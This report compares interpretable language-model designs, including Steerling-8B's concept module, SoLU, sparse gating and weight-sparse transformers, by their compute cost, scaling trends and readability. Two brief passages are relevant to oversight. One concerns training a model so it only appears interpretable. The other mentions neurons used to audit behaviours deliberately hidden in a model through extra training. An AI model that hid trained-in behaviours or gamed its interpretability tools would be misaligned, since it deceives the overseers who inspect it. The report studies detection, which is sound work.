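| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 51.6% | 57.8% | 48.2% (Llama 2 7B) | 67.3% (OLMo 2 7B) |
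| Instruction-tuned | 33.6% | 45.4% | 27.9% (Llama 2 7B) | 55.4% (Llama 3 8B) |

Steerling-8B's base model scores 6.2 points, or 11%, below the average, so the paper's figure is about right. But the gap grows to 11.8 points, or 26%, after instruction tuning. Compared with the best model in each row, the base model is 15.7 points behind and the instruction-tuned model is 21.8 points behind.

The Steerling-8B base model's lead over Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B depends on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Steerling-8B scored 44.4% on it, while Llama 2 scored 13.1% and DeepSeek scored 17.4%. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B averages 53%, slightly below their 54% and 55%. Its GSM8K score was only 14.0% before a final stage of training that added more mathematics and code.

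A mistake in training also hurt the model. The main run hid more and more of the text as it went on, until about 80% of the tokens were missing. Steerling-8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. The final stage went back to hiding less of the text and raised the score by 17 points, to 46.4%. Some of the remaining gap could still come from this mistake.

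The other base models' scores come from their developers' reports, and the instruction-tuned models' scores come from several papers and a public leaderboard. These sources don't all use the same testing methods. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, OLMo 2 7B scores 79.8% while the other five base models score between 46% and 53%, a difference large enough to suggest a different test format.

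A model with a concept module can be about as capable as Llama 2 7B, even with less compute. But the models compared differ in data, compute and training method, so the comparison can't show how capable Steerling-8B would have been without the module. Better training data could hide any loss of capability caused by the module, and the masking mistake could make the loss look larger than it is. The diffusion method alone doesn't explain the shortfall, since LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, scored 61.8% as a base model and 54.7% after instruction tuning, although it too used more compute than Steerling-8B.

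### The readability scores

Madsen and colleagues measured four properties of the concept module after each stage of training.

| Measure | Better if | Main run | After the final stage | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (error in detecting labelled concepts) | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (overlap of known and unknown concepts) | lower | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
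| Share of the logits from concepts | higher | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between labels and promoted tokens (1 to 5) | higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss is hard to interpret because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage, and a detector gets credit for every correct "no". If a typical passage had ten labels, a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0027. The rating of 3.8 for the promoted tokens is easier to interpret, since on the judge's scale 4 means that the tokens mostly fit the label and 3 means that they partly fit.

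Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that all four measures improved with compute. Larger transformers were better at detecting concepts and at keeping known and unknown concepts apart, while more training text brought the tokens each concept promotes closer to its label. No single split of a compute budget between model size and training data is therefore best for all four measures.

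The company also emphasises that it could forecast the measures for Steerling-8B from small models. Fits based on compute alone were close for three measures. On the fourth, the independence loss, Steerling-8B did better than predicted (1.55 against 2.16). The more detailed fit, which uses model size and tokens separately and matches the small models better, predicted a loss of 0.62, so by that fit Steerling-8B's known and unknown concepts overlap much more than expected.

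These scores support the claim that the module works better in larger models, but not that larger models are easier to understand as a whole, because all four measures cover only the module and not the transformer's internals.

### Whether the concepts drive the predictions

A LessWrong post about the Steerling-8B release objects to training a model on its own explanations. It argues that a loss that rewards activations for matching labels "could make the model appear interpretable" even if the named concepts have no causal effect on the model's decisions. The post calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training against the tool used to inspect a model.

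The company's technical report doesn't mention the post, but it addresses the problem by distinguishing two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if changing a concept changes the output by the amount the explanation predicts. It is semantically faithful if the label fully describes what the concept encodes. Madsen and colleagues say the exact sum guarantees causal faithfulness, but leakage can still make a label incomplete.

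The guarantee applies only to deleting a concept's contribution while holding the other parts fixed, which changes the logit by exactly the amount shown. If the module had given that concept a different activation in the first place, the residual would have changed to compensate, and the prediction would have stayed the same. In ordinary use, the activations therefore describe the vector behind the prediction without determining it. The objection is partly right, although training did favor useful concepts by randomly removing the residual.

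Steering provides a more demanding test. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the hidden state in the transformer's later layers and had a language model judge the resulting text. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly they pushed. For the rest of the evaluation they scored the text from 0 to 2, once for how clearly it expressed the concept and once for quality:

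| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt, after the main run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the final stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In the final stage of training, the model learned to respond to steering, and a small trial suggested this had almost no effect on its capability. Steering then expressed concepts more strongly than prompting did, but still produced much worse text. So the concept vectors do influence the transformer, although less cleanly than an exact sum might suggest.

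Outside researchers Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) also tested the released Steerling-8B in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They examined whether small changes to the input that affect the model's predictions also affect its known concepts. About 500 concepts were enough to account for nearly all of the effect, and the researchers conclude that the predictions depend almost entirely on those concepts.

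Another possible explanation is that the concepts and the prediction are both calculated from h, so a few hundred unrelated measurements of h might pass the same test. When Barbiero and colleagues let only 16 concepts contribute, the score followed the formula √(1 − K/16), where K is the number of concepts they had counted so far. This is the expected result if the test counts independent directions, whatever the concepts mean. Restricting the model to 16 concepts also made its predictions worse.

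### A small comparison with a dense baseline

Barbiero and colleagues also trained four small concept models and an ordinary model of similar size on simple children's stories. All five used the GPT-2 architecture and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, and the concept models used 623 concepts.

| Design | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept on the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts only, no residual | More than 10 times the ordinary model's | Strong |
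| Unrestricted residual | Much closer to the ordinary model's | About a third as strong |
| Similar to Steerling | Much closer to the ordinary model's | Weakest of the four |
| ICRM, their own design | Lowest of the four | About twice as strong as with an unrestricted residual |

The figures for the Steerling-like model aren't fully comparable with the other models' figures, because the researchers changed its concepts by adding vectors to early layers but set the other models' concept activations directly. The Steerling-like model did well in a separate steering test, where suppressing a group of concepts made the related words almost disappear and promoting the group made those words about as likely as in the model with no residual.

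Relying on these named concepts alone made predictions far worse, since a tenfold increase in perplexity is a gap of 2.3 nats. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models, and they claim in their abstract that models built on their theory match ordinary ones. However, they report that a residual closes most of the gap, not all of it. Even a perplexity 1.1 times as high is a gap of about 0.1 nats.

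ICRM keeps its residual from influencing the concepts and trains the full model to respond to a changed concept as the concept-only part would. This makes its concepts more useful for control than those of a model with an unrestricted residual. But when the researchers switched off the residual, ICRM's perplexity rose to about the level of the concept-only model, so most of its advantage over that model came from the residual, which people can't interpret.

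## Whether the cost grows or shrinks with scale

In the Guide Labs study, concept models' loss fell faster with compute than that of ordinary models, while CRATE fell further behind GPT-2 as both grew. Each comparison covers a narrow range and has its own distortions, so neither is enough to establish the trend, even for its own family of models.

### The families side by side

The penalties in the table are in their original units unless there is good evidence for a conversion. Converting model size to compute is fairly safe. Liu and Gore (2026) regrouped published losses from two sets of dense models in *Neural Scaling Universality* and found that the best model size grew as the square root of training compute. So if both models are the best size for their compute, a design that performs like a model 30% smaller uses (1/0.7)², or about 2, times that model's compute, and one that performs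 like a model half its size uses 4 times as much. The wider range given earlier for SoLU, 1.4 to 4, also allowed for other amounts of training text. The multipliers for Backpacks and CRATE-alpha come from the simple scaling rule and are rougher.

| Design | Largest size trained | Held equal | Penalty | Trend with scale | What becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU alone | Not stated | Parameters, text | 2–4 times the compute | Grows | MLP neurons, by informal inspection |
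| SoLU with LayerNorm | 50 billion | Parameters, text | None detected | Flat | Strong activations of 60% of MLP neurons, but 42% in the largest model |
| sgatlin | 4 billion | Training FLOPs | None; better than dense | Ahead at all four budgets | The gate's choices, tested only in a four-layer model |
| Monet | 4.1 billion | Text; 8–10% more parameters than dense | 0.6–1.7 benchmark points | No sign of shrinking | Groups of experts for broad subjects |
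| Backpack | 350 million | Parameters, text | 0.13 nats; about 2 times the compute | Unclear | The final sum |
| ProtoT | 12 layers | Width, depth, text | 0.13 nats | Nearly constant in nats over two sizes | 32 channels per layer, most with several themes |
| CRATE-alpha | 120 million | Parameters | Up to 0.29 nats; up to 5 times the compute | Unknown | Not tested in language models |
| Weight-sparse transformer | 475 million weights, mostly zeros | Capability | 100–1,000 times the compute | Unknown | Small circuits for simple tasks |
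| Concept module | 8 billion; matched pairs only up to about 10²⁰ FLOPs | Training FLOPs | No multiplier published | Seems to shrink | The output layer, except for a residual |

Only two rows give penalties measured with one method over a wide range of scales. SoLU with LayerNorm covers a 5,000-fold range of model sizes, and sgatlin covers a 60-fold range of compute. Neither shows a growing penalty, but both designs restrict only the MLP neurons. The two designs with the largest penalties have no measured trend.

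### Why ruling out superposition should cost more in larger models

Theory can fill some of the gap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) adapts the toy model that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. The network is trained to compress up to 10,240 features into m numbers and then recover them, where m represents the width of a language model's residual stream. Like words, some features are common and others are rare.

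Adjusting a training setting called weight decay can turn superposition up or down without changing the data. Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero, so rare features lose their vectors. Reversing it pushes every feature's vector towards length 1, so none are lost.

Without superposition, the network stores the m most common features perfectly and ignores the rest. Its loss is proportional to how often the ignored features occur:

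loss ∝ Σ pᵢ, summed over every feature i ranked below m

where pᵢ is how often feature i is active. If pᵢ falls with rank as 1/i^α, and α is greater than 1, the loss falls as m^(−(α − 1)).

With superposition, every feature has a vector, and the loss comes from overlaps between vectors. Two random vectors of length 1 with m entries have an average squared dot product of 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the interference. In the experiments, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, and faster when α was above about 1.5.

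Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output table as the feature's vector. The squared overlaps between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as m^(−0.91), close to the prediction. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1.

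An α of 1 is bad news for a model that can't use superposition. With n features in total, the share of feature occurrences that it ignores is about ln(n/m)/ln n, which falls very slowly. For 50,000 features, the formulas give:

| Width | Occurrences ignored without superposition | Loss without superposition, relative to width 1,000 | Loss with superposition, relative to width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
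| 1,000 | 36% | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 30% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 23% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 8,000 | 17% | 0.47 | 0.13 |

Forbidding superposition would therefore worsen the scaling exponent, and the compute multiplier would keep growing.

However, limited width accounts for only part of a language model's loss. Liu and Gore divide the reducible loss into terms for limited training, limited width and limited depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) attributes the depth term to layers that do similar work and average out one another's errors. Under the theory, when a compute budget is split optimally, the three terms are in the ratio 3:2:1, and doubling the width takes 64 times the compute and halves all three.

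Suppose that a model without superposition and its baseline both have a reducible loss of 1 at width 1,000. After a 64-fold increase in compute, the baseline's reducible loss is 0.5. The constrained model's is 0.25 + 0.27 + 0.08, or about 0.61, because its width term has barely fallen. Since reducible loss falls with the sixth root of compute, the multiplier is (0.61/0.5)⁶, or about 3. After a second 64-fold increase, it is about 13. A designer could reduce the multiplier by making the constrained model wider and shallower, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

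Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, add a reason to distrust small experiments, because banning superposition raises the loss relatively little in a narrow network and much more in a wide one. They found a critical width, which grows roughly as k × ln(n/k) for n features with k active at a time. Below it, even a network free to use superposition leaves some features out, and widening helps little. Above it, such a network represents every feature, and its loss falls in inverse proportion to its width. With 10,000 equally common features, 50 of them active at a time, their approximate formulas put the loss without superposition at about 7 times the loss with it at width 1,000, and at about 12 times at width 2,000.

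### More interference or a worse exponent

A design can also discourage superposition without forbidding it. Features still share directions, but they interfere more than they would in an ordinary model. Liu and Gore argue that such architectural changes alter a scaling law's coefficients but not its exponents. In their formulas, the compute needed to reach a given loss is proportional to the square of the width coefficient. At every scale, a design that raised interference by 10% would need 1.21 times the compute, and one that doubled it would need 4 times.

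The paper presents this as a hypothesis that needs more verification. It can't hold for every change of architecture, since Gundlach and colleagues found different exponents for transformers and LSTMs. But it is useful for sorting interpretable designs. A design that adds interference should have a fixed compute multiplier, while one that makes the model drop features should have a growing multiplier.

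By this test, the cost of most current designs should not grow with scale, because they leave superposition in the residual stream intact. SoLU and sgatlin act on MLP neurons. A Backpack has far more sense vectors than each vector has entries, so the senses must overlap. The concepts in the Guide Labs concept module must overlap too, because its library has 33,732 known concepts and the vectors in the 1.5-billion-parameter model have 2,304 entries. Madsen and colleagues write that the module "sidesteps superposition by construction", since each concept has its own learned vector. This removes the need to search for the concepts' directions, but the concepts still share dimensions, so the theory gives no reason to expect the module's cost to grow.

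Weight-sparse transformers come closest to the ban on superposition that should, in theory, hurt larger models more, because they discourage the model from spreading a feature over many residual channels. Among designs that restrict neurons, SoLU without LayerNorm is the best test of this prediction. Elhage and colleagues found that it did hurt larger models more, but they gave only the overall range of 30–50%, so the growth might reflect either an exponent or a coefficient.

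The prediction rests on several assumptions:

- **The features are like tokens.** Liu and colleagues measured overlap only in the output table. Nobody knows whether more abstract features have similar frequencies.
- **Storage is the bottleneck.** The toy model only stores features and reads them back. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review proofs that, for some families of tasks, a network needs more width to compute new features than to store them. A ban might therefore cost more in MLP layers than the toy model implies.
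- **Features are independent.** A network could store related features, such as several kinds of car, as one broader feature at little cost.
- **The ban is complete.** Real designs leave routes around it, which may be why they work as well as they do.

The dense models that interpretable designs are compared against may also improve. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could get better performance from smaller models by encouraging superposition, and they interpret nGPT, an existing design that fixes the length of its vectors, as a step in that direction. If dense models improve in this way, interpretable designs will have to perform better to match them.

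### What could make the penalty shrink

A library with a fixed number of concepts takes up a smaller share of a larger model. If a transformer's width and depth both double, its parameters grow about eightfold, while the library only doubles. Madsen and colleagues expect the library's share of parameters to fall from 4% at 8 billion parameters to below 1% in frontier models. But this assumes that 33,732 named concepts will still be enough. A frontier model presumably makes finer distinctions than a small one, and if the library grew with the model, its share would fall less. Backpacks have shown no such decline so far. Sense vectors made up 25% of the parameters in the smallest of the original Backpacks, 30% in the next and 27% in the largest.

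Wider layers have more neurons, so more features could have one each. In weight-sparse models, extra width lowers loss and makes circuits smaller when the number of nonzero weights stays fixed. But in ordinary training, some of the new neurons represent new distinctions. Elhage and colleagues saw neurons split as models grew. Where a small model had one neuron for hexadecimal text, a larger one had separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. Because the number of features in use grows with width, wider layers can give each feature its own neuron only if the number of neurons grows faster.

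Sparse gating reduces the compute each neuron needs. Schug found that the best sgatlin models at each compute budget had very many parameters per FLOP. A gated model can therefore have more dedicated neurons at the same training compute, although they all take up memory. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI hope to combine gates with weight sparsity, but they haven't trained such a model. They suggest that if each token uses only some of the weights, a model might keep more nonzero weights without mixing features in them.

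### Constraining more of the model

A natural hypothesis is that a design costs more if it constrains more of the computation. The extremes of the table fit. Weight-sparse transformers constrain every large matrix and have by far the highest cost. CRATE-alpha redesigns both halves of every layer and may need about 5 times the compute. Designs that restrict only neurons or only the output mostly need 2 times or less. The Dual-Stream Transformer provides a more controlled test, since Kerce and Fox tightened its restrictions step by step, and the loss rose at each step. (Some of that rise may come from the parameters that the restrictions removed.)

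Several cases fit badly:

- sgatlin replaces every MLP in the model and still beats dense layers at equal FLOPs.
- SoLU constrains the same neurons with and without LayerNorm, but the penalty is large in one case and undetectable in the other.
- A strict concept bottleneck constrains a single vector near the output. In the small models of Barbiero and colleagues, it raised perplexity more than tenfold.
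- In weight-sparse transformers, multiplication by zeros could account for the whole 100- to 1,000-fold increase, so their position at the top of the ranking may say more about chips than about readability.

Capability seems to depend more on how much information can bypass the constraint than on how much of the model the constraint covers. LayerNorm amplifies the patterns that SoLU suppresses, a concept module's residual carries whatever the concepts miss, and CRATE-alpha has a residual connection around its sparse code. In all three, adding the bypass improved capability, though only slightly in CRATE-alpha's image tests. It also made the readable parts a less complete account of the model.

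If this is right, the trend depends on whether larger models use the bypass more or less. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts' share of the output rises with compute, which suggests that larger models use the bypass less. But that share includes unnamed concepts, so more of the output could pass through the module without becoming easier to explain. sgatlin is still hard to explain on this account too. Its MLP layers don't seem to reduce capability, yet they have no obvious bypass unless combinations of neurons serve as one.

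### Equal loss with less to read

A design can also become less useful with scale while its capability cost stays the same. For SoLU models with LayerNorm, the capability cost, measured by loss, did not change with size from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, but the gain in readable neurons fell from about 25 percentage points to 9. Nobody knows how much capability the largest model would lose if its share of readable neurons were brought back to 60%, or whether SoLU could reach that share at all.

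The most informative measure would be the compute needed to reach both a given loss and a given level of readability. By that measure, SoLU's disadvantage may have grown with scale after all. The same problem is clearer in weight-sparse transformers, which Gao and colleagues could not keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Some of the decline may come from the measurement if neurons in the largest model represent concepts too sophisticated for a quick rating. A stronger rater could find meanings that the original raters missed. It could also change how the models compare, as when using a larger guessing model erased most of CRATE's lead over GPT-2.

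Readability can also improve with scale. Circuits shrank as weight-sparse models grew wider without gaining nonzero weights, and the concept module's scores improved with compute. Compute alone explained 50–75% of the variation in those scores, while model size and training text considered separately explained 62–94%. The scores don't cover the transformer beneath the module.

### An experiment that would settle the trend

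The existing studies each lack something that a decisive test needs. The SoLU comparison had well-matched models but a weak measure of readability. The Guide Labs study had dense twins, but it trained them at different compute budgets from the concept models and stopped at about 10²⁰ FLOPs. A better experiment could work as follows:

1. Train three versions of one model: a dense baseline, an interpretable version with its bypass, and an interpretable version without it. SoLU is a good first candidate, because LayerNorm is the bypass and is easy to remove. A few runs of the baseline with the extra LayerNorm would show what that layer does by itself.
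2. Use the same five compute budgets for all three, from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs. At each budget, train five model sizes (three at the largest), so that each version can have its own best size.
3. Give each version the same number of tuning runs at the smaller budgets, and extend the settings to larger models by the same rule.
4. Repeat some runs with different random starting weights to find out how much the loss varies by chance.
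5. Fit the scaling curves to the first four budgets and publish the predictions before training at the fifth.
6. At a fixed depth, train several widths of each version. If the theory is right, the version without a bypass should gain less from width.
7. Test readability in every layer, on randomly chosen neurons, attention heads and directions in the residual stream. The tests should cover weak activations as well as strong ones, and check each explanation by changing the part and predicting the effect. Raters shouldn't know which version they are looking at.

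With about 20 training tokens per parameter, the best model sizes would range from roughly 90 million to 9 billion parameters. The main runs, excluding tuning and repeats, would take about 10²³ FLOPs, 1.4 times the compute Guide Labs used for Steerling-8B.

The losses would have to be accurate to about 0.01 nats, because in the earlier example of three designs that start with the same gap, the design whose gap never closes and the one with a slightly worse exponent differ by only 0.009 nats after a hundredfold increase in compute, and by 0.025 nats after a 10,000-fold increase.

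The readability tests would then help explain the result. If the version with a bypass kept a fixed multiplier while the version without one fell steadily behind, the small loss in capability would depend on the bypass. Weak activations in the larger models should then contribute more to the prediction and be harder to explain.

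## What the cost means for frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and its developer competes on both capability and price. With an interpretability penalty, the developer must either spend more to match an ordinary model or release a weaker model for the same money.

### A $100 million training run

Suppose an ordinary frontier model takes $100 million of compute to train. If running the model accounts for 80% of its lifetime compute, the low end of the NVIDIA and Amazon estimates cited earlier, then running it costs another $400 million. The table shows what an interpretable model with the same loss would cost, assuming the multiplier applies to both training and running the model. The last column shows the cost of training an ordinary model as good as an interpretable model trained for $100 million.

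| Compute multiplier | Training | Running | Total | What $100 million of training buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense baseline) | $100 million | $400 million | $500 million | A $100 million model |
| 1.05 | $105 million | $420 million | $525 million | A $95 million model |
| 2 | $200 million | $800 million | $1 billion | A $50 million model |
| 100 | $10 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion | A $1 million model |

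The running costs are the least certain part. A design that needs twice the compute because it predicts slightly worse could catch up by using a larger model and more text. The best model size grows roughly as the square root of training compute, so that model would be about 1.4 times as large, and the total would be about $770 million. Weight-sparse transformers, by contrast, take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to run as well as to train, so the last row is the low end of their range.

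A developer could easily bear a multiplier of 1.05, since routine design choices matter more. The residual stream changes that Chen and colleagues tested, for example, were worth a factor of 1.25. A multiplier of 2 is affordable for a rich company but hard to justify in a race. With a scaling exponent of 0.15, a rival who spent the same amount on an ordinary model would have a reducible loss about 10% lower, and the developer would need customers or regulators who valued readability enough to make up for that. Nobody could plausibly bear a multiplier of 100. The rival's reducible loss would be half as high, and a model that cost the rival $500 million would cost the developer $50 billion to match.

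It is harder to say which row a given design belongs in, because nobody has measured a multiplier near this scale. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and works at 40% of its full speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. That is 700,000 times the largest budget at which the Guide Labs study had both ordinary and concept models. Suppose a design at 10²⁰ FLOPs has the multiplier of 1.55 and reducible loss of 1.0 from the earlier example. If the multiplier stays fixed, the frontier run costs $155 million. If the gap in nats stays fixed instead, the multiplier grows to about 15 and the run costs $1.5 billion. Developers can't yet tell from the small experiments which cost to expect.

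Concept models also need labelled text, and Guide Labs had to label more than a trillion tokens. At frontier scale, labelling would add relatively little compute. Labelling a token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter of the labelling model, while training on it takes about 6 per parameter of the main model. A labelling model one hundredth the size of the main model would therefore add about 0.3% to the training compute.

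### Reading the whole calculation or only its last step

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI write that weight-sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs describe the loss in capability from their concept module as a small offset, and expect the module's share of the parameters to fall below 1% in frontier models. These positions are compatible because they concern different depths of readability.

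Suppose a model closes a nested Python list with one bracket when it needs two. In OpenAI's sparse model, a researcher can trace the mistake to an attention head that averages open brackets over the whole text, and predict that the model will fail on other long lists. In a concept model, the researcher might find that a concept for flat lists raised the score of the single bracket, and could turn that concept down. But an ordinary dense transformer activated the concept, and the concept module doesn't show why.

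Reading only the model's last step may be enough for a developer who wants to record which topics influenced an answer, or to suppress one of them. Checking whether the model reached its answer by an unacceptable route requires reading the earlier steps too, and no design that loses little capability makes those readable.

The 1% figure is also a share of parameters, whereas a developer setting a budget needs to know how much capability is lost. A small module could still make the transformer beneath it less capable by pulling it towards labelled concepts. Guide Labs' scaling results suggest that this effect is small, but the company hasn't published the compute multiplier that would settle the question.

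Gated designs like sgatlin change more of a model's internal computation than a concept module does, and they outperformed dense layers at equal FLOPs. A developer would still need to find out what they cost in dollars and whether the gates' selections stay meaningful in models with more than four layers.

### Small models for studying common mechanisms

A developer could leave the frontier model as it is and use a small interpretable one to learn how language models solve particular problems. OpenAI proposes cataloguing the circuit patterns that recur in its sparse models so that researchers know what to look for in frontier models. It says its findings are "no guarantee" that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

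The multiplier hardly matters here because the models are so small. Training OpenAI's larger circuit model, which has 475 million weights, for one pass over 35 billion tokens takes about 10²⁰ FLOPs. That is about $140 of chip time at the prices above, and still only thousands of dollars if the code wastes most of the chip's capacity. The researchers' time costs more, because each circuit they examined by hand took about a day.

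The best evidence that a sparse model's circuits can help explain dense models is the bracket error, which Gao and colleagues predicted from the sparse model's circuit and then found in dense models of similar ability. This finding would carry over to a frontier model only if that model counted brackets in the same way. It may not, because a much more capable model has the capacity for a better method and training favors learning one. Researchers could test this by using the small model's circuit to predict a new mistake in the large model, or the effect of a new edit, and checking whether the prediction holds.

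A small model can also help answer general questions about how networks store information, even if it wasn't built to be interpretable. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers had noticed that many of the connections they calculated between features went unused over millions of tokens. They suspected interference but couldn't confirm it, so Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer in which they could score each connection by how strongly it affected the output and whether it helped. In this case, only a broad regularity has to transfer to the larger model, which is a weaker requirement than an identical circuit.

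### Sparse models bridged to a dense one

With bridges, users get the dense model, so its capability and running cost don't change. The evidence for bridges so far consists of the two hand-picked edits in four-layer models described earlier.

Bridges don't remove the cost of training a sparse model, though. A sparse model that explained everything a frontier model does would have to be about as capable as the frontier model. At a multiplier of 100, training it would cost $10 billion, unless copying a finished model takes much less compute than learning from text. The total would be about $10.5 billion, which is roughly a fifth of the cost of serving a sparse model directly but 21 times the cost of the ordinary model alone.

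The approach makes more sense for a narrow set of inputs, such as requests the model ought to refuse, because a much smaller sparse model might be enough to imitate the dense one on them. Researchers would then have to show that the two models agree because they work in the same way, both on the training inputs and on new ones. They would also need to measure how much of the dense model's behaviour the sparse one fails to reproduce, since that could include what they most want to find.

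### Readable models for a narrow task

When a readable model does a whole job by itself, findings about it don't have to transfer to another model. Rudin's three-rule model for predicting rearrest is an extreme example. For narrow language tasks, even a large increase in training cost may be tolerable. If an ordinary model for sorting insurance letters cost $1,000 to train, a weight-sparse one would cost $100,000 at a multiplier of 100, which some insurers would pay. It is unclear whether the sparse model would be good enough, because OpenAI's sparse models stop being readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and researchers have tested their circuits only on simple choices in Python code.

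A readable model could also work alongside a frontier model, checking or adjusting its output. The evidence for adjustment is better, since Hewitt, Chen and colleagues used edits to a small Backpack to correct GPT-J, a dense model about 35 times the Backpack's size. Checking is harder because the readable model has to detect problems in the output of a much more capable model, and nobody has shown that any of these designs can do that.

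### What researchers can already read in ordinary models

The value of an interpretable design depends on how much more readable it is than an ordinary model. Several studies from 2026 suggest that ordinary models are more readable than researchers used to believe, which would make any loss of capability harder to justify.

Arora and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 459,000 MLP neurons. The task was to choose the right verb for a sentence such as "The athlete that the managers like", which needs a singular verb even though the nearest noun is plural. They looked for circuits in three steps:

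1. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the scores of the singular and plural verbs, using 300 pairs of sentences.
2. They kept the neurons with the largest contributions and froze all the others at their average activation.
3. On 40 new pairs, they measured how much of the difference survived. They also did the reverse, freezing the circuit and leaving the rest alone, to see how much of the difference disappeared.

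About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Earlier researchers had found much larger circuits, partly because they measured the MLP's output vector, where all the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Measuring each neuron's activation before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP, a better method of estimating contributions, closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. It treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplication for a given sentence, so it needs one backward pass instead of the ten used by the older method.

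Researchers also examined two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the step from city to state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

None of this required retraining the model or giving up any capability. But the sentences came from four simple templates, and freezing neurons at their averages is the same weak test that OpenAI's researchers used on their sparse models. The test also left attention running normally, so the 200 neurons weren't responsible for the whole computation. And identifying the neurons that matter for one choice of verb doesn't show what they do in other text.

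Cammarata estimates that 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In Cammarata's account, many neurons that appear to mix meanings spread from one meaning to a neighbouring one during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, but the standard for interpretability has also changed. Someone who counts a chain like the one from "iy" to "do it yourself" as a single job will find far more single-job neurons than someone who requires a simple rule. Cammarata's closer inspections also used small samples.

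The essay's most relevant result for developers concerns InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. After that, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If the same holds for language models, some changes that developers make for other reasons would also make the models easier to interpret. But this is Cammarata's own assessment of a small vision model, so it is only weak evidence about language models.

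In the technical paper that followed the essay, Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons could be used to predict their activations correctly. A language model given a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with the ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off, but only where the neuron was strongly active.

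Other evidence comes from what neurons add to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the Gospel of John. The neuron has two unrelated meanings if judged by the texts that activate it, but its output does the same thing in both. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

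They also found that facts are spread across many neurons, since they usually had to alter a large number of them to make a model answer a factual question wrongly. Most of these neurons represented ideas related to the fact, so a person can understand how the model stores it, but only by piecing many of them together.

In the second part of the study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons for safety work. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model through extra training. A developer can do all of this with an ordinary model, with no capability cost (a multiplier of exactly 1).

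### What the critics dispute

Reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article that draws on MIT Technology Review's reporting. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

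Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because Hilton's figure is about a model's workings as a whole and Cammarata's is about individual neurons. Someone who knew what every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B does would still face about 100 billion pairs of neurons that might interact. Many of those interactions may be noise, as Turner and colleagues found in their one-layer model, but a person has to separate out the noise before interpreting the rest.

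In the most detailed reply, inneratom-ai questions how sparse ordinary models are. Goodfire reported that one model could do without 92.2% of its activations, but this figure left out an expert that runs on every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the models sort tokens among their experts. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hadn't yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, and planned a separate test of the 90% claim.

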